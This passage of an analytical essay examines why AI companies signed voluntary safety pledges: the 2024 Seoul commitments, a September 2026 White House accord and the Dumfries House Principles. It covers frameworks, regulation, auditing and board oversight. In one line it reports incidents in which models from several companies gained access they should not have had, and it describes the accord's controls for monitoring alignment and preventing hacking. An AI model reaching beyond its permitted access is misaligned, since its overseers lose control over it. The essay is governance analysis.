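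Most of the sixteen companies tested their models in some way, but only three had a published framework with limits in it. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, was therefore too generous when he said in NCC Group's *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI Development* (2024) that the pledge's aims matched the current practices of most frontier AI companies.

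The explanation predicts that those three would go on publishing, and they have. It cannot account for the other thirteen, seven of which wrote their first framework after signing. It doesn't fully account for Google either, which published its framework only four days before signing and may have timed it for the summit, in which case the pledge was part of the reason for the framework.

### A common standard would cover rivals too

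A company with expensive safety rules benefits if its competitors have them too. If one developer tests a model for a month before launch and its rival tests for only a day, the careful developer loses a month of sales. A shared pledge should reduce that loss. Amazon's David Zapolsky called the commitments "the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish global norms", and Google DeepMind's Tom Lue expected them to establish best practices "among leading developers".

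Meta had a slightly different aim, which its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, described as "continued streamlining of international initiatives". A single set of expectations would cost less to meet than the four that a large American developer was dealing with by May 2024: the White House commitments, the Hiroshima code, the promises made at Bletchley Park and the coming EU AI Act.

If companies accepted limits because they expected their rivals to do the same, they would probably loosen those limits when rivals didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this and gave competition as a reason, which is the best evidence for this explanation.

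The text of the pledge is evidence against the idea that companies signed mainly to bind their rivals. A company with that aim would have wanted some way to check on its rivals, or a clause releasing it from its promise if they cheated, and the pledge has neither. Some companies may have asked for such terms and failed to get them. Or perhaps nobody insisted on them because nobody thought the promise to halt development would matter soon.

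The hope for simpler rules has mostly been disappointed. OpenAI, for one, now keeps two separate frameworks.

### Preparing for regulation, or putting it off

Hendrycks said the pledge "helps lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". IBM's Christina Montgomery also spoke well of regulation, provided it was "effective" and came with corporate accountability. A company that expects a law has good reason to help design the voluntary version first, because legislators often copy what already exists. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both require safety frameworks, a format the companies and METR had worked out themselves.

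A less flattering explanation is that a voluntary promise lets a company tell legislators that regulation can wait. Anley doubted that this would work, and expected the EU to go ahead with its AI Act, Britain to follow with something milder, and the United States to keep relying on its power to bring companies together. He was right about the EU, whose governments gave the Act final approval on the day of the Seoul announcement, but Britain still has no such law.

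California's SB 1047, which preceded SB 53, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols and follow them, much as the signatories had promised to do in Seoul. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic decided, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk supported it. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The opposition shows that several signatories were more willing to promise a safety protocol than to be legally required to have one. It doesn't prove that they signed in Seoul to avoid a law, because they had other objections to the bill, including a preference for federal rules.

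There is therefore no reason to assume that all sixteen companies had the same regulatory motive for signing. Hendrycks wanted the pledge to lead to law, but a company could also sign it in the hope that it would replace law.

### Good standing at a low price

Anley also listed benefits unrelated to risk. Signing would help a company keep its customers' confidence and present itself as cutting-edge, and was "a smart move to align and engage with the concerns of global governments". NCC Group sells security services, so it has an interest in companies thinking this way, but the argument is sound. Cohere and IBM sell mainly to businesses, which ask their suppliers about risk. Inflection, which had just lost most of its team, was turning to business customers too. It probably gained a good deal from appearing on a list with OpenAI and Google, though whether it signed for that reason is a guess.

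Signing was easy because each company would judge itself against its own thresholds and had months before anything was due. Promises like this attract both companies that intend to keep them and companies that don't, and nobody can tell which are which when they sign.

If companies signed mainly to improve their reputations, some should have taken the credit and done little else. Four of the thirteen that supplied quotations have published no framework for severe risks: IBM, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and Zhipu. Of the three that supplied no quotation, Naver has published a framework, but Samsung and Mistral have not. With numbers this small, a supportive statement was almost useless for predicting which companies would keep their commitments.

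Where a company is based is a better guide to whether it has published a framework. Nine of the eleven American signatories have done so, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. One plausible reason is that American developers face more questions from journalists, campaigners and their own staff, so failing to publish one would hurt their reputations more. The American signatories also include most of the companies with the strongest models, which had more to write about.

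Signing placed little burden on the companies, so they had little reason to refuse, but that doesn't explain why they signed. Nor does it easily explain why ten of the original signatories published frameworks, because a framework exposes a company to bad grades and, since SB 53, possibly to fines. The best explanation for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is probably that they already believed in frameworks, wanted other companies to have them and saw little risk in saying so. For IBM and Inflection, a desire for standing fits the record better than the other explanations.

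### The Chinese companies

Singer reports that the creators of the pledge approached Chinese companies shortly before the summit, once they realised that it would need support in the world's second AI power. Only Zhipu signed. This may be partly because China, according to Singer, often launches its own version of an international idea, in the Communist Party's vocabulary, before it joins the foreign one, since a policy with visible Chinese roots has more legitimacy at home. In 2023 it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the declaration at Bletchley Park.

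On this account, the companies were waiting for a domestic text. The timing fits MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024 and were on the Seoul list by early February. It doesn't fit DeepSeek, Alibaba or the other companies that signed the Chinese commitments but not the Seoul ones. Singer had hoped many more would sign in time for Paris. The late approach may also have mattered, since a large company would probably want to know the Chinese government's view before signing a foreign government's text, but this is an inference.

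Zhipu's reasons are less clear. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, appears to take the dangers of AI seriously, judging by what he has said and signed. As a start-up, Zhipu also had more to gain than Alibaba did from being named alongside OpenAI and Google. It may also have hoped to improve its standing in Washington, but the US Commerce Department put it on an export blacklist in January 2025. Despite Zhang's apparent concern about safety, Zhipu has not published a safety framework.

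### The Korean and Gulf companies

Naver and Samsung had an obvious reason to sign, because their own government was hosting the summit and a refusal would have embarrassed it in front of the foreign press. Both companies also made the business pledge the next day, which suggests they were willing to support whatever the hosts put forward.

The host's influence can't be the whole explanation, because four other Korean companies, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom, made only the business pledge. Either the organisers didn't ask them to sign the stricter commitments or they declined. Of the two Korean companies that did sign, Naver published its framework within a month, which suggests it wasn't signing just out of politeness, while Samsung wrote about AI on phones and other devices.

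G42 needed American goodwill more than any other signatory did. Since late 2023 the United States had required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft's investment in G42, announced a month before the summit, came with a binding agreement on responsible AI and assurances to both governments. A public promise on safety was therefore useful to G42. Kiril Evtimov, its technology chief, said signing was a way of "safeguarding our technological advancements" and benefiting humanity.

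G42 put unusual effort into security and outside checks, as we would expect if it signed to reassure Americans. It wrote a detailed security plan and promised outside compliance reviews. However, a company that simply cared about safety might have written the same document.

TII, also in Abu Dhabi, has published no framework. It gives its language models away, so it may have had less need to convince a foreign partner that it could keep a secret. A single account of Gulf companies' motives would not fit both firms.

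### The White House accord of September 2026

Two later pledges by many of the same companies offer another way to study their motives. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All six companies had already signed the Seoul pledge. Microsoft and Amazon, which had also signed in Seoul, did not sign the accord.

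The accord calls for four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
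- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The third and fourth layers go well beyond the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", and did not mention their boards. None of the four layers is a limit on a model's capabilities or a promise to stop.

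The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company must form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each must also have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Stan names SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the sixth company, so SpaceX appears to have accepted these duties itself, which it never did with the Seoul pledge.

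How much an audit reveals depends on its scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine a whole organisation, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. It proposes graded levels of assurance, so that readers know how much a given audit can establish, and it also recommends oversight of the auditors. If an accord only requires companies to hire an auditor, they can choose a lenient one. The auditors also report to the board, and the public may see very little.

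Board oversight is less new. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that the EU's code of practice already requires companies to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance about how they manage risk. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had signed that part of the code in 2025, so they were already more or less obliged to do what the accord called for. Meta had refused to sign the code, so the change is bigger for Meta.

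### What the accord suggests about motive

The companies signed at a bad moment for their reputations, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models gained access they shouldn't have had. Congress was deadlocked on AI, and the president opposed new legislation. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the accord as a stopgap for a federal law and noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims.

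*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Londono (2026), at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Both reactions fit the view that companies sign voluntary pledges partly to keep stricter rules away.

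Anthropic's Dario Amodei doesn't fit this explanation. He told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start, which was easy to say on the day, but Amodei has since called for binding limits on his own industry. As with the Seoul pledge, people signed the same text with different hopes for what would follow.

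In the accord, six leading companies agreed to outside auditors once their home government asked and the incidents had become embarrassing. They could probably have accepted a stronger commitment than "if at all" in Seoul in 2024 if the hosts had insisted, although fewer companies might then have signed. The weakness of a voluntary pledge therefore reflects both what the companies wanted and how hard governments pushed.

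### The Dumfries House Principles

The other pledge of late 2026 is much less demanding. King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, launched ten principles on 4 December after running confidential talks. Its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those whose staff contributed. The foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

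It isn't clear that anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the companies signatories, citing the BBC. The foundation refers only to contributors, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the principles have no list of signatories. It is safest to say that the companies helped write the principles and have publicly welcomed them.

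The wording is very general. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, lists one principle that "prudence at the frontier is common sense" and another that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". It would be hard to show that a company had broken either of these.

| | Seoul pledge | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
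|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | September 2026 | December 2026 |
| Companies | Twenty signatories | Six signatories | Contributors, with no list of signatories |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds set by each company | Not among the four layers | "Prudence at the frontier" |
| Promise to halt | Yes | Not among the four layers | No |
| Outside audit | Explain it, "if at all" | Yes | No |
| Board oversight | No specific provision | Yes | No |
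| Deadline | French summit, February 2025 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |

The most natural explanation is that the companies took part in Dumfries to gain good standing. They got a reception at Buckingham Palace and accepted no duty that anyone could check. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, used the occasion to say that safety should set "the pace of progress". He may well believe it, and OpenAI has delayed models this year, but the principles don't require the company to delay any more.

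The companies have added checks since Seoul but have not repeated the promise to halt. An auditor costs a large developer some money and may embarrass it, whereas stopping work on a leading model could put it behind its rivals. Four of the accord's six signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had by then weakened their own promises to pause. The omission fits both the view that companies promise what is easy and the view that they will accept a burdensome limit only if their rivals do too. A pledge to halt that took effect once every major developer had signed, and that outsiders could verify, would help show which view is right. Companies that meant what they said about rivals would have no reason left to refuse it.
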